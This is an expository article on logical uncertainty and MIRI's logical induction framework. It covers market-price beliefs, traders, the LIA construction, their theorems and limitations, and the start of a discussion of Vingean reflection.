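Convergence to coherent probabilities doesn't restrict a reasoner's beliefs at any particular time. A program could assign 90% probability to both "odd" and "even" until it finished a year of squarings, and still be coherent in the limit. An embedded agent needs sensible probabilities before then. MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* describes two parts of this problem: respecting logical relations between claims and matching how often similar claims are true.

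Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016), in *Inductive Coherence*, solve the first part. They consider a program that produces a new set of probabilities at each stage n, and sequences of sentences that a program can write out in polynomial time. Their definition of inductive coherence has three conditions:

- The probability of a contradiction approaches 0.
- If each sentence in a sequence provably implies the next, the probability given to the nth sentence at stage n settles on some value.
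- If three sequences are such that exactly one of their nth sentences is provably true for every n, the probabilities of those three sentences at stage n approach a total of 1.

Most of the strength of these conditions comes from the third. If one sequence consists entirely of theorems, we can fill the other two with contradictions. Their probabilities approach 0, so the probability of the nth theorem at stage n must approach 1. This holds even if the proofs of the theorems grow so quickly that the reasoner hasn't found any of the recent ones. Similarly, if each program in a family can output only one number, the reasoner must learn that "the nth program outputs 0" and "the nth program outputs 1" exclude each other, without having to run the nth program.

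The paper proves that a modified version of Demski's prior has this property. The modified version draws random programs instead of random sentences, and accepts either everything a program prints or none of it, depending on whether it finds a contradiction with what it has already accepted. One short program can print every theorem in an easy pattern, so it soon appears in most samples, along with all those theorems. The method is very slow, since stage n can require searching for proofs up to 2ⁿ symbols long.

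The Benford test concerns the other part of the problem. It is named after Benford's law, which implies that in sequences such as the powers of 3, about 30.1% of the numbers (a proportion of log₁₀ 2) begin with the digit 1. Among the first 20 powers of 3, six do. The test uses powers of 3 that grow extraordinarily fast. The first is 3³ = 27, the second is 3²⁷, or about 7.6 trillion, and the third is a tower of exponents containing about 7.6 trillion 3s. No one knows a feasible way to find the first digit of the third number or any later one. A program passes the test if its probability for "the nth number begins with 1" approaches log₁₀ 2 as n grows, even though it has far too little time to compute the digit.

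Garrabrant and several colleagues found a program that passes, assuming that no fast program can find a pattern in these digits. A later, more general method uses the results of small computations, as they finish, to predict the results of large ones. MIRI reports that it eventually gives the right probabilities on every predictable subsequence of the observed results, but with only very weak bounds on how long this takes.

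The two solutions were hard to combine. *Inductive Coherence* acknowledges that its method might not give a probability of 10% to the claim that a distant digit of π is 7. Demski's original prior was already known to have this difficulty. Jeremy Hahn's notes from a 2013 workshop include the requirement that a reasoner who learns that 90% of a sequence of statements are true should give each one a probability of about 0.9 unless logic dictates otherwise. The notes also discuss how existing priors fail this requirement.

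*A Problem with the Modified Demski Prior* describes a flaw in the modified version, and *Modified Demski Prior Problem Revision* clarifies that it arises when the reasoner adds each observed result as an axiom. Suppose 90% of the statements in a sequence are true, in no predictable order, and the reasoner has observed the first 1,000. A program that guesses "true" at random 90% of the time is right about 82% of the time. Its chance of getting all 1,000 right, and so remaining consistent with the axioms, is about 1 in 10⁸⁶. A program that prints nothing about the first 1,000 statements can't contradict any of them, and needs only a few extra symbols to specify where to start guessing. Programs like this soon make up nearly all of the surviving probability, and their guesses about the next statement don't reflect that 90% of the statements are true.

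## How does logical induction price computations that have not been run?

Later in 2016, Garrabrant and colleagues published logical induction, a method that handles both logical relations and frequencies. It treats a reasoner's probabilities as market prices and requires only that no fast betting program can make unlimited profits from them at limited risk. A program can profit by comparing prices if they break a rule of logic, or by keeping count of past results if the prices don't match how often similar claims turn out to be true.

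### Prices and proofs

The reasoner works in numbered stages called days, and later days may take far longer to compute than earlier ones. On day n it writes down a finite list of sentences, each with a price between 0 and 1, and every other sentence has a price of 0. If the price of a sentence A is 0.40, anyone can buy a share in A from the reasoner, or sell it one, for 40 cents. The share is worth $1 if A is true and nothing if A is false.

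The sentences can be any claims in a formal language such as that of Peano arithmetic. One might be the claim that the program behind the $100 ticket outputs an odd number. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) gives the example of the claim that another program will cooperate. Before finding a proof, an agent dealing with that program could have some degree of confidence that it will cooperate.

Writing down every price separates what the reasoner already believes from what it could work out. Most people know that "1 + 1 + 1 + 1 is even", but they would have to count if the sentence contained a long row of 1s. The reasoner's list of prices shows whether it has counted yet.

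A separate program, called the deductive process, releases theorems day by day and never withdraws one. In the standard example, by day n it has released every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. A proof that retraces a long computation is long, so the results of such computations usually arrive late unless they have a shorter proof. The reasoner has to find good prices before then, without being told what the theorems mean. Garrabrant and colleagues compare its information to a series of messages such as "#92305 or #19666 is true".

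In this theory, a world is a way of marking every sentence true or false, much like a state of Garber's calculator. A world is plausible on day n if it marks all the theorems released so far as true and follows the rules for "and", "or" and "not". Until the deductive process settles the ticket program's output, it is odd in some plausible worlds and even in others. As with Eisenstat's prior, a program can check which markings of a finite set of sentences are plausible.

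### Traders

A trader is a program that places orders each day. Its orders usually depend on the day's prices, which the market hasn't set yet, so for each sentence the trader outputs a formula that gives the number of shares to buy at any given prices. A negative number means selling. The formula can use current and past prices and fractions, and can combine them by adding, multiplying and taking the larger of two numbers. It can also divide by a quantity after replacing any value below 1 with 1. Every such formula is continuous, which means that a small enough change in the prices changes the order only slightly.

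The criterion applies only to traders that write their formulas for day n in time polynomial in n, so the limit on their computing time can grow from day to day.

One of the paper's examples is a trader that compares the price of a sentence A with the price of "not not A". It orders these amounts:

- shares of A: the price of "not not A" minus the price of A
- shares of "not not A": the price of A minus the price of "not not A"

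Suppose a share of A costs $0.40 and a share of "not not A" costs $0.50. The trader buys 0.1 shares of A for 4 cents and sells 0.1 shares of "not not A" for 5 cents. The two sentences have the same truth value in every plausible world, so the trader's payout on A equals what it owes on "not not A". It can make this 1 cent profit without any information about what A means.

The trader's daily profit in dollars is the square of the gap between the prices. If the gap stays at 0.1, the trader earns a cent a day forever. If the gap is 1/n on day n, the daily profits are $1, $1/4, $1/9 and so on, which never add up to more than about $1.64. But a trader that places orders n² times as large makes $1 a day from the same gaps, still without risk. To keep both traders from making unlimited profits, the gap has to shrink much faster than 1/n.

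### When a trader exploits the market

Suppose a market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, and a trader buys one share a day. The deductive process releases the sentence on day 10. A second trader also buys one share a day at 50 cents, but of a sentence that Peano arithmetic can neither prove nor refute. The table gives the value of each trader's shares, minus their cost, in the plausible worlds.

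| After day | Trader in "1 + 1 = 2" | Trader in the undecidable sentence |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | −$4.50 or $4.50 | −$4.50 or $4.50 |
| 10 | $5 | −$5 or $5 |
| 100 | $50 | −$50 or $50 |

The trader in "1 + 1 = 2" never risks more than $4.50, and its gains grow without limit, so it exploits the market. The other trader's possible gains also grow without limit, but so do its possible losses.

To state this formally, let Tᵢ be the cash and shares that a trader gains or gives up on day i, and let W(T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₙ) be the value of its total holdings in world W. The trader exploits the market if the set of values

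W(T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₙ), for every day n and every world W that is plausible on day n,

is bounded below but not above.

**The logical induction criterion:** a market satisfies the criterion, relative to a deductive process, if no polynomial-time trader exploits it.

A market that satisfies the criterion is called a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that for every deductive process, some program computes a logical inductor.

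A trader can exploit a market even if the shares it buys never pay out. Suppose it buys ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten shares of B at 30 cents, for a total of $5, and the deductive process later releases "A or B". At least one of the sentences is true in every world that is still plausible, so the shares are together worth at least $10. This holds even if Peano arithmetic proves neither A nor B. If the trader could keep buying at those prices, it would exploit the market.

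### How the criterion differs from the Dutch book argument

In the classical Dutch book argument, any guaranteed loss counts against the reasoner, even a loss to a bookmaker who knows one more theorem. Limiting the bookmaker to polynomial time would not fix this, because a program can store a finite number of answers in its code. For every theorem, there is therefore a fast trader that buys one share of that theorem on day 1 and then stops. To keep all of these traders from profiting, a market would have to price every theorem at $1 from the start, which would make it logically omniscient again. The logical induction criterion instead permits these one-time profits and rules out unlimited ones, which require a method that keeps working.

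The limit on risk is also necessary. Without it, the trader that bet on the undecidable sentence would count as exploiting the market, as would a trader that bet against it, and no price could prevent both from doing so.

Because the criterion allows limited losses, it doesn't determine the price of any particular sentence on any particular day. A logical inductor could price "odd" at 97 cents today for no reason. But it couldn't keep overpricing an endless series of such tickets in a way that a fast program could detect and profit from.

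### A sentence about its own price

Some sentences are about the market itself. A program computes the prices, so arithmetic can describe them. For each day n, we can use the same trick as in a quine to write a sentence Cₙ that is true if and only if its own price on day n is below 50 cents.

Every price for Cₙ seems to be wrong. If the price is below 50 cents, Cₙ is true and a share is worth $1; otherwise, Cₙ is false and a share is worth nothing. A trader that bought one share whenever the price was below 50 cents and sold one share otherwise would gain at least 50 cents on Cₙ at any price, so no market could avoid losing money to it.

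The predictor in the referendum example had a similar problem, because it could write only 0 or 1 and the voter did the opposite of either. A market can also set prices between 0 and 1, but this helps only if traders can't react to arbitrarily small differences in price. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require traders' formulas to be continuous, which they interpret as giving traders only finite-precision access to prices.

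In a comment on Yuan's post, Oscar Cunningham explains that a continuous trader can't switch abruptly from one side of a bet to the other at a chosen price, but has to change its order gradually over some small price interval. For example, a trader in Cₙ could buy one share at 49 cents or less, sell one share at 51 cents or more, and order 100 × (0.50 − p) shares at any price of p dollars in between. It would buy half a share at 49.5 cents and nothing at 50 cents. If the market sets the price at 50 cents, Cₙ is false and its shares are overpriced by 50 cents, but this trader doesn't profit from the mistake.

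Garrabrant and colleagues prove that in any logical inductor, the price of Cₙ on day n approaches 50 cents as n grows. If the price were below 49 cents on infinitely many days, a continuous trader could buy shares on those days, and each would turn out to be worth $1. If it were above 51 cents on infinitely many days, a trader could sell shares that turned out to be worthless.

If the threshold in the sentences is 80 cents, their price approaches 80 cents. The proportion of these sentences that are true also keeps returning close to 80%. The price is sometimes just below the threshold and sometimes at or just above it, and no fast trader can find a pattern to profit from. The paper compares this to asking someone how likely it is that, at 10 a.m. tomorrow, a brain scanner will find them less than 80% confident in this very claim. Becoming sure of either answer would make that answer wrong.

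Each price near 50 cents is temporary. After day n, whether Cₙ is true depends only on the result of a finished calculation. The deductive process eventually proves or refutes Cₙ, and the price of Cₙ then approaches $1 or $0.

### Finding prices that one trader can't beat

Garrabrant and colleagues construct a program, LIA, that has to prevent infinitely many traders from exploiting its prices. In its basic step, LIA reads a single trader's formulas and then sets one day's prices to counter that trader.

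This is easy if the trader deals in only one sentence. If it would buy at some prices and sell at others, continuity guarantees a price in between at which it does neither. If it would buy at every price, LIA can set the price at $1, the most a share can be worth. If it would sell at every price, LIA can set it at $0.

With several sentences, the trader's order for one may depend on the price of another, so the proof defines a rule that adjusts all the prices at once. The rule adds to each price the number of shares the trader would buy, or subtracts the number it would sell, then lowers any result above 1 to 1 and raises any result below 0 to 0. This rule is continuous because the trader's formulas are. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem states that any continuous rule that sends every point of a cube to a point in the same cube leaves at least one point where it was. The theorem holds in any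 number of dimensions, so the cube can have one dimension for each sentence.

At such a point the adjustment changes nothing, so for each sentence the trader must be ordering no shares, buying at $1 or selling at $0. It can't profit from any of these in any world.

The theorem guarantees that these prices exist but doesn't show how to find them. Repeating the adjustment may not find them. If the price of A is 0.40 and the price of "not not A" is 0.50, the trader that compares them places orders that raise the first price by 0.1 and lower the second by 0.1. This swaps the prices, and the next adjustment swaps them back.

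The exact solution may also be impossible to write as a fraction. For example, a trader that orders ½ − p² shares of A at price p orders zero shares only when p is 1/√2, or about 0.7071. On day n, LIA therefore goes through all finite lists of fractional prices until it finds one at which the trader would gain at most 1/2ⁿ dollars in any world. Such a list exists because the formulas are continuous, so prices close enough to the exact solution meet this limit. The trader can gain at most 50 cents on day 1, 25 cents on day 2 and so on, so its total gains never exceed $1.

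### Combining all the traders

LIA combines all polynomial-time traders into one trading firm and sets prices that the firm cannot exploit. It lists the traders the same way that the construction of a pseudorandom sequence lists bettors.

A single trader with unlimited losses could ruin the firm, so LIA gives each trader a budget. Suppose a trader has a budget of $5. Its past trades have lost $4 in the worst plausible world, and today's order could lose another $2 there. LIA halves the order so that the total loss can't exceed $5, and cancels all of the trader's later orders. If a trader never risks as much as its budget, LIA leaves its orders unchanged.

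A trader that exploits the market has some limit on its losses, but LIA isn't given that limit. The firm therefore includes a copy of each trader for every whole-dollar budget. LIA multiplies the orders of the kth trader's copy with a budget of b dollars by a weight of 1/2ᵏ⁺ᵇ. The kth trader joins on day k, so the firm has only finitely many different traders on any day. Each trader still has infinitely many copies, but those with budgets too large to have affected its orders so far all place the same orders, so LIA can add them together in one step.

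The weights limit the firm's total losses to $2, even if every copy loses its whole budget. If any trader could make unlimited profits at limited risk, one of its copies could too. The firm would receive a fixed fraction of those profits and lose at most $2 on everything else, so it would also exploit the market. But LIA sets each day's prices so that the firm's total gains never exceed $1. Therefore, no polynomial-time trader can exploit LIA.

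This argument also gives a limit on how much each trader can win. The firm gains at most $1 and can lose at most $2 on its other copies, so no copy can contribute more than $3. For the third trader with a budget of $5, the weight is 1/256, so the trader's own profit can't exceed 3 × 256 = $768. For the thousandth trader with the same budget, the limit is a 304-digit number of dollars. Both limits are finite, as the criterion requires, but the second is too large to give any practical protection.

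Proofs affect the prices only through the budgets, because the search for prices limits the firm's gains in every world, including worlds that contradict known theorems. Suppose the deductive process releases A. Worlds in which A is false are no longer plausible, so traders that sold shares of A have definitely lost money on them, and some will reach their budget limits. Traders that bought shares of A can spend more, because their budgets no longer have to allow for those shares being worthless. The firm's trades therefore shift toward buying A, and LIA has to raise the price.

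### Why the prices take so long to compute

Every step of LIA finishes, so the prices are computable, but Garrabrant and colleagues call the running time "abysmal". For example, suppose the firm trades in 100 sentences and LIA tries prices in steps of a tenth of a cent. There are about 10³⁰⁰ combinations of prices. For each one, LIA may have to check the firm's gains under as many as 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) ways of marking the sentences true or false.

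A better search might avoid much of this work, but no logical inductor over Peano arithmetic can compute all its prices in polynomial time. A diagonal argument using the sentences Cₙ shows this. If a market's prices took only polynomial time to compute, a trader could compute them too. On day n it would compute the price of Cₙ and so learn whether Cₙ is true. It would then buy one share if the price was below 50 cents and sell one share otherwise. The trader submits this order as a fixed number, not a formula that depends on the price, so it meets the continuity requirement.

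The trader would gain at least 50 cents each time. If it waited for the deductive process to settle each bet before making the next, it would never risk more than 50 cents, and it would exploit the market. Like the contrarian program, which could defeat a predictor only if it had time to run it, this trader needs time to run the algorithm that sets the prices. LIA is too slow for any polynomial-time trader to run, so the strategy fails against it.

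Polynomial time is "not crucial to the definition" of logical induction, according to Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*. Their longer 2016 paper notes that a stricter time limit would allow faster but "dumber" logical inductors. If traders had only n² steps, for example, market prices would not need to reflect any pattern that takes longer than that to exploit.

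A logical inductor can also be made to resist slower, more powerful traders by skipping days. The post *logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes* proves that if the market keeps only days 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on, so that day 2 to the power 2ⁿ becomes day n, it resists exponential-time traders, provided the deductive process skips the same days. For large n, a polynomial-time trader in the original market has more time on the nth of these days than an exponential-time trader has on day n of the new one. So if an exponential-time trader could exploit the new market, a polynomial-time trader could exploit the original by copying its trades on those days and doing nothing on the others. But reaching day 4 of the new market requires computing the original's prices for day 65,536.

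The paper doesn't give a definite running time for LIA, because the running time depends heavily on the order in which LIA lists the traders and the fractions. According to the paper, logical inductors in general probably face a trade-off between how long each day's prices take to compute and how many days the prices take to settle.

No program can calculate in advance how many days that will be. Suppose a program could take any sentence and any margin, and output a day after which the sentence's price stays within that margin of $1 if the sentence is a theorem. We could then decide whether any sentence A is a theorem by running two searches at once. One would look for a proof of A. The other would look for a margin, and a day later than the program's output for that margin, on which A's price is outside the margin. If A is a theorem, only the search for a proof can succeed. If A isn't a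 theorem, its price settles below $1, so the other search succeeds once it tries a small enough margin. One of the searches would always finish, which would give us a general method for deciding what Peano arithmetic can prove, and no such method exists.

Garrabrant and colleagues did not intend logical inductors for practical use. They suggest trying a less computationally demanding version on a narrow subject, with a limited collection of very fast traders and standard approximation methods for finding nearly stable prices. They leave it as an empirical question whether such a program would learn to respect logical patterns.

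## What does a logical inductor come to know, and what does it leave out?

The prices of a logical inductor must eventually reflect every pattern that a polynomial-time trader could keep profiting from. Garrabrant and colleagues derive many theorems from this, mostly by supposing that the prices lack some desirable property and then describing a trader that would make unlimited profits at limited risk. The traders below buy and sell at sharp thresholds to keep the examples simple. In the full proofs, traders change their orders gradually as the price moves, because their formulas have to be continuous.

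### Prices settle down

The price of every sentence converges to some limit. If the price of a sentence A kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60 cents forever, a trader could repeatedly buy one share below 40 cents and sell it above 60 cents, making at least 20 cents each time. It would never hold more than one share, so never risk more than 40 cents. A trader that bought 10 shares on the first dip, 100 on the second and 1,000 on the third would earn more, but its possible losses would have no limit, so it wouldn't count as exploiting the market.

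This theorem holds for every order in which a program might release the proofs. Someone who chooses the order therefore cannot keep the inductor's probability for an unsettled sentence oscillating forever, although Demski showed that they can do this to a simple Bayesian reasoner.

The limiting prices are also coherent. Suppose A and B can't both be true, and their prices settle at 30 and 40 cents while "A or B" settles at 60 cents. Once the deductive process has released "not both A and B", a trader can sell one share each of A and B for 70 cents in total and buy a share of "A or B" for 60. The payouts cancel in every plausible world, so the trader gains 10 cents a day by repeating the trade.

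### Believing theorems before their proofs arrive

Demski's prior also becomes coherent in the limit. Logical inductors improve on it mainly in what they learn before the limit. Suppose every sentence on an infinite list is a theorem, and a program can write out the nth sentence in time polynomial in n. Then the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches $1 as n grows, however long the proofs are.

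For example, suppose a very slow program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, but Peano arithmetic can prove this only one input at a time, by retracing each run. The sentence "on input n, the program outputs 0, 1 or 2" takes almost no time to write, so these sentences form a list of the required kind. If their prices on the main schedule (the nth sentence on day n) kept falling below 90 cents, a trader could buy one share, wait for the deductive process to finish the run, collect $1 and then buy another. It would make at least 10 cents each time and never have more than 90 cents at stake. This would count as exploitation even if the waits were enormous, because the definition has no time limit.

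Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who worked with the brilliant but often unrigorous Srinivasa Ramanujan. After checking enough of Ramanujan's claims, Hardy could reasonably trust new ones that he could not yet prove.

The schedule of one sentence a day is arbitrary. The odd-numbered and even-numbered sentences each form an efficient list, so the market must also learn to price two sentences a day correctly. By the same reasoning, it must learn to price sentence n² correctly by day n.

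The market also learns how sentences relate to each other. On day n, the prices of "the program outputs 0 on input n", "it outputs 1" and "it outputs 2" approach a total of $1. If they were 50, 40 and 30 cents, a trader could sell one share of each for $1.20 and later pay out $1, without knowing which output is right. The same holds for more complicated relations. If exactly three sentences in every group of seven are true, the seven prices approach a total of $3, even while the individual prices don't show which three are true.

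### Programs that stop and programs that don't

Suppose a fast program can list other programs, all of which eventually stop. The price of "the nth program stops" on day n then approaches $1, since any program that stops can be proved to stop. If the listed programs instead provably run forever, the price has to approach $0, so a logical inductor can't price every such sentence at $1.

Some programs run forever, but Peano arithmetic can't prove that they do. For such a program, the price of "this program stops" never settles at 0. But the day-n price of "the nth program stops within f(n) steps" does approach 0 as n grows, for any computable f, however fast it grows. If this price kept rising above 15 cents, a trader could sell a share each time and wait for the deductive process to run the program for f(n) steps. The share would then be worthless, and the trader would keep the 15 cents.

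This is consistent with the halting theorem, which rules out a program that correctly decides whether every program halts. A logical inductor can be wrong on any finite number of days, and no program can calculate in advance when its mistakes will end.

### Distant digits of π

Many sequences contain true and false sentences in no recognisable order. The usual example is "the nth digit of π is a 7", but a polynomial-time trader could compute that digit on day n. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore use much more distant digits, at positions given by the Ackermann function. The first three positions are 3, 7 and 61, and the fourth is far too long to write out, but the sentences themselves are still short.

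Such a sequence is pseudorandom with frequency 10% if no efficient method can select infinitely many of its sentences so that the proportion of true ones approaches anything other than 10%. The method may use the market's prices. No one has proved that these digits of π qualify. If they do, the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches 10 cents.

Suppose the price of a share that pays $1 if a digit is 7 instead kept falling to 8 cents. A trader could buy one share whenever this happened, and wait for the deductive process to settle that digit before buying another. Its first 1,000 shares would cost $80. About 100 of them would pay $1, so it would make about $20, or 2 cents a share. If the first 30 digits included no 7s, it would be down $2.40. But the proportion of 7s among its purchases approaches 10%, so from some point on it stays above 9%. The trader can therefore lose only a limited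 amount, while its profits grow without limit. If the price kept rising to 12 cents, another trader could sell 1,000 shares for $120 and pay out about $100.

The trader has to wait between purchases because each digit takes longer to compute than the one before. If it bought a share every day, unsettled shares would pile up. With 1,000 of them, there could be a plausible world in which none of the digits is a 7 and the trader has lost $80. This possible loss would keep growing.

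A price of 10 cents is temporary. When the deductive process settles a digit, the price of the sentence about that digit moves to $1 or $0. If a fast rule could pick out positions where 7s are more common, the price of a 7 at those positions would eventually have to rise.

### Calibration

A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 80% of the days when they give an 80% chance of rain. Logical inductors have a similar property. Suppose the deductive process will eventually prove or disprove every sentence on a list, and we look at the market's price for the nth sentence on day n. If the proportion of true sentences among those priced near 80 cents converges, it converges to a value near 80%. If only 70% were true, a trader could profit by selling each share for 80 cents and paying out 70 cents on average.

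The proportion of true sentences doesn't always settle. Garrabrant and colleagues describe sentences that come in groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. Every sentence in a group makes the same claim, that one particular distant digit of π is even. A sensible reasoner would give each sentence a probability of 50%. But at the end of each group, more than 90% of all the sentences so far belong to that group, so either more than 90% are true or fewer than 10% are. The reasoner then looks badly calibrated, even though it had no better probability to assign. In such cases the theorem guarantees only that the proportion keeps returning close to the assigned probability.

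The market price can still converge to 50 cents here. Garrabrant and colleagues prove this using a looser definition of pseudorandomness, which requires testing only selections spaced far enough apart for old results to arrive between new bets.

Calibration is a weak standard, since a reasoner whose 80% predictions come true too rarely can fix its record by also assigning 80% to a few sentences it is certain are true. The paper therefore also proves that if the proportion of truths among the sentences a trader's method selects converges, the average price of those sentences converges to the same value.

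### Beliefs about current beliefs

A logical inductor also learns what its own prices are. Let A₁, A₂, … be an efficient list of sentences, and let Bₙ be the sentence "on day n, the price of Aₙ is between 60 and 80 cents". The introspection theorem guarantees that the price of Bₙ on day n approaches $1 on days when the price of Aₙ is inside this range, and $0 on days when it is outside. This guarantee requires the price of Aₙ to be inside or outside the range by some margin, which can shrink towards zero as the days pass.

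Suppose Aₙ costs 70 cents and Bₙ costs only 50. A trader can't calculate the market's prices in polynomial time, but its formula can refer to them. It can therefore buy a share of Bₙ whenever the price of Aₙ is well inside the range, and sell one whenever that price is well outside. The deductive process will later repeat the market's calculation and settle the bet.

The margin is necessary because a continuous trader must shift gradually from buying Bₙ to selling it as the price of Aₙ falls past 60 cents, so it can't reliably profit very close to that price. The prices of the self-referential sentences in the previous section end up inside a margin like this.

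### Comparison with the universal semimeasure

If Peano arithmetic can neither prove nor refute A, the price of A settles strictly between $0 and $1. Suppose the price fell towards $0. A trader could buy one share at 50 cents, another at 25 cents, another at 12.5 cents and so on. The trader would spend less than $1 in total and own more and more shares, all worth $1 in some plausible world.

A logical inductor can also learn from observation. We can add symbols b₁, b₂, … that the axioms don't mention, to stand for successive bits from a camera. The limiting prices then give a probability to every finite string of bits. We can compare these probabilities with the standard ideal for predicting sequences, the universal semimeasure, which grew out of Ray Solomonoff's work in the 1960s. The universal semimeasure M gives a string σ the probability that a computer will print something beginning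 with σ if we choose its program by tossing coins. Short programs are more likely to come up, so M gives more probability to strings with simple explanations. It is called a semimeasure because some programs stop printing, so the probabilities that the next bit is 0 or 1 add up to less than 1.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that there is a constant C above 0 such that, for every finite string σ,

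P∞(σ) ≥ C × M(σ)

where P∞(σ) is the limiting price of the claim that the bits begin with σ. If C were 1/1,000, the limiting prices could never fall behind M by more than a factor of 1,000, however long the string. That is about the cost of giving probability ½ to ten bits that M predicted with certainty.

The reverse is false, because P∞ exceeds M by arbitrarily large factors on some strings. Some infinite sequences encode a consistent assignment of true or false to every sentence of arithmetic that agrees with Peano's axioms. No program, even one that can toss coins, has a positive chance of printing any of these sequences, so M gives them a total probability of 0, while the limiting prices give them a positive probability.

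As Garrabrant and colleagues note in their shorter paper, M is uncomputable. The limiting prices are also uncomputable, although a program can approximate them. The theorem therefore compares two uncomputable objects, and gives no guarantee about how well the prices on any particular day would predict the camera.

### What the theorems imply about a single bet

The other theorems have a similar weakness. If we set all of a logical inductor's prices on day 23 to 0, it is still a logical inductor, because traders can make only limited profits from one bad day. Satisfying the criterion is therefore no evidence that the prices on a given day are good.

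The delay before prices improve could be extremely long. Suppose the trader that buys 7s at 8 cents is the thousandth on LIA's list and never loses as much as $5. Its profits can then reach the limit of about 10³⁰³ dollars from the previous section. At a profit of 2 cents a share, LIA could underprice the 7s about 5 × 10³⁰⁴ times without breaking any guarantee.

Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within a fixed distance of each other. Garrabrant and colleagues open their paper by asking how much this should raise our confidence that infinitely many pairs differ by exactly 2. Their theorems don't provide a number. They also don't provide a probability for the one $100 ticket that the program has a minute to decide on. Even for an endless series of tickets, they don't establish how far into the series the prices become reliable.

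*Logical Induction* acknowledges the poor rates and defends the theory as an ideal. It notes that nobody can run Solomonoff's predictor either, yet statisticians and machine-learning researchers routinely use its basic method of combining many predictors, rewarding accuracy and penalising complexity. The paper expresses the hope that logical induction will inspire practical methods in the same way. This hope is reasonable, but the comparison doesn't show that a practical version would learn quickly.

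Critch and Krueger (2020) give a similar assessment in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*. They credit logical inductors with predicting other programs well and with not treating the output of a deterministic computation as a random event. But they note that the theory gives no upper bounds on what a limited reasoner can do. Someone would need such bounds to know what a rival program could not foresee. They also note that the theory gives no useful estimates of how much computation a limited reasoner needs for a given task. Critch also co-wrote the paper that introduced logical induction.

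Levine's survey for mathematicians calls logical induction "one answer" to the problem of logical uncertainty, but doesn't discuss how long an agent would have to wait for reliable prices.

Keeping only the prices from selected days can make the market resist exponential-time traders, but it doesn't reduce the computation needed to reach good prices. *Logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes* also notes that the prices on the selected days can satisfy this stronger criterion even if the prices on the full sequence of days never converge.

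### Choosing what to think about

A person deciding about the ticket would concentrate on facts that might help determine its value. LIA cannot do this. It works through its list of traders and prices whatever sentences they trade in, whether or not anyone needs to know about them.

Garrabrant and colleagues suggest that a separate program could decide how to spend computing time. It could use a partly trained logical inductor to estimate which facts are likely to be related to the question, and it could train the inductor further when it judges that to be the best use of the time. They describe this idea as purely speculative.

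LIA also doesn't invent theories the way a scientist does. *Logical Induction* argues that logical inductors solve the problem of old evidence in a weak sense, because they keep finding new patterns in data they have already seen. But LIA finds these patterns by trying every polynomial-time method in turn, and that doesn't explain how Einstein came up with a theory that fitted Mercury's orbit.

### Universal claims

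Like Demski's prior, logical inductors fail Gaifman's condition. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, a program that searches it for a contradiction will run forever, but the price of "this program never stops" need not approach $1.

"Logical Induction" says that this condition had to be given up to keep the other desired ones. Keeping the prices of undecidable sentences away from $0 and $1 also has a benefit, since anyone who later adopts such a sentence as a new axiom can update all the prices on it and still have a logical inductor. If an agent's bets all have deadlines, it is enough that the market assigns a high probability to the program not stopping within any given computable time limit. But the theory doesn't determine, even roughly, how confident the agent should be that the program never stops.

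### Impossible suppositions

Mathematicians often ask what would follow if some claim were true, even when it turns out to be false. In 1993, asking what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false could give a useful answer about elliptic curves. Once the theorem had a proof, mathematicians could derive any statement from its falsehood, including 1 = 2.

A logical inductor's answer to a question like this is a conditional probability, the price of "A and B" divided by the price of B. Early on, the ratio can be nonsense. In an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, a market charges 12 cents for "A and B" but only 1 cent for B, which makes A 1,200% likely given B. They cap the ratio at 100%. If B is consistent with the axioms, the ratio eventually becomes reasonable. But if B can be disproved, both prices approach 0 and nothing guarantees a sensible ratio between them. Traders can't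 correct it, because shares in both sentences end up worthless whatever would have followed from B.

*Logical Induction* suggests that the answers should be reasonable while a refutation is still far off, because the market has to account for worlds where B is true until then. The paper has no theorem to support this. The missing theorem matters for an agent choosing between actions, since "my program takes the $5" is refutable if the program in fact takes the $10.

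## How can a reasoner trust conclusions it cannot yet predict?

The program with a minute to choose between $40 and the $100 ticket might do better if it could pay for a year's delay and finish the squarings first. Suppose it expects to conclude "odd" half the time and "even" half the time, and each conclusion is right with probability r. If it concludes "odd", it takes the ticket, which is then worth 100r dollars on average. If it concludes "even", it takes the $40. Its average return is 50r + 20 dollars, which is $70 if its conclusions are always right but exceeds the ticket's present value of $50 only if r is above 0.6. To decide whether to pay for the delay, the program therefore has to judge how far to trust a conclusion it hasn't reached yet.

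In a 2015 report for MIRI, Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares call this kind of reasoning Vingean reflection, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. They focus mainly on agents that improve themselves. Such an agent can reason about its smarter successors only in general terms, because it would have to be as smart as they are to predict exactly what they will do. The same is true of an agent's own later thinking, since a program that could predict the result of a year of squaring wouldn't need to spend the year computing it. Demski and Garrabrant see no deep difference between the two cases, since an embedded agent's future self is just another part of its environment.

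The article *Vingean reflection* uses the chess computer Deep Blue as an example. Its designers couldn't predict its moves, but they knew how it searched through possible continuations, so they had good reason to believe its moves would tend to win. In the formal theory, an agent may likewise refer to its successor's actions only in general statements, such as "whatever the successor does, it will first have proved that the action is safe".

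### Why logical omniscience erases the problem

A logically omniscient agent never has to trust a conclusion it can't predict. As Demski and Garrabrant explain, if such an agent knows its future actions will be rational, it also knows what they will be. It can work out the best response to everything it might observe, and its later self only has to look up the answer. An omniscient ticket program would pay nothing for the year's delay, because it would already know whether the output is odd.

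A limited agent can't copy this method. If it will make 20 yes-or-no observations before it acts, a complete plan needs a response to each of about a million possible sequences of answers, although its later self will face only one. Demski and Garrabrant object that planning like this gives the larger task to the agent's earlier and less capable self.

### Proofs and the Löbian obstacle

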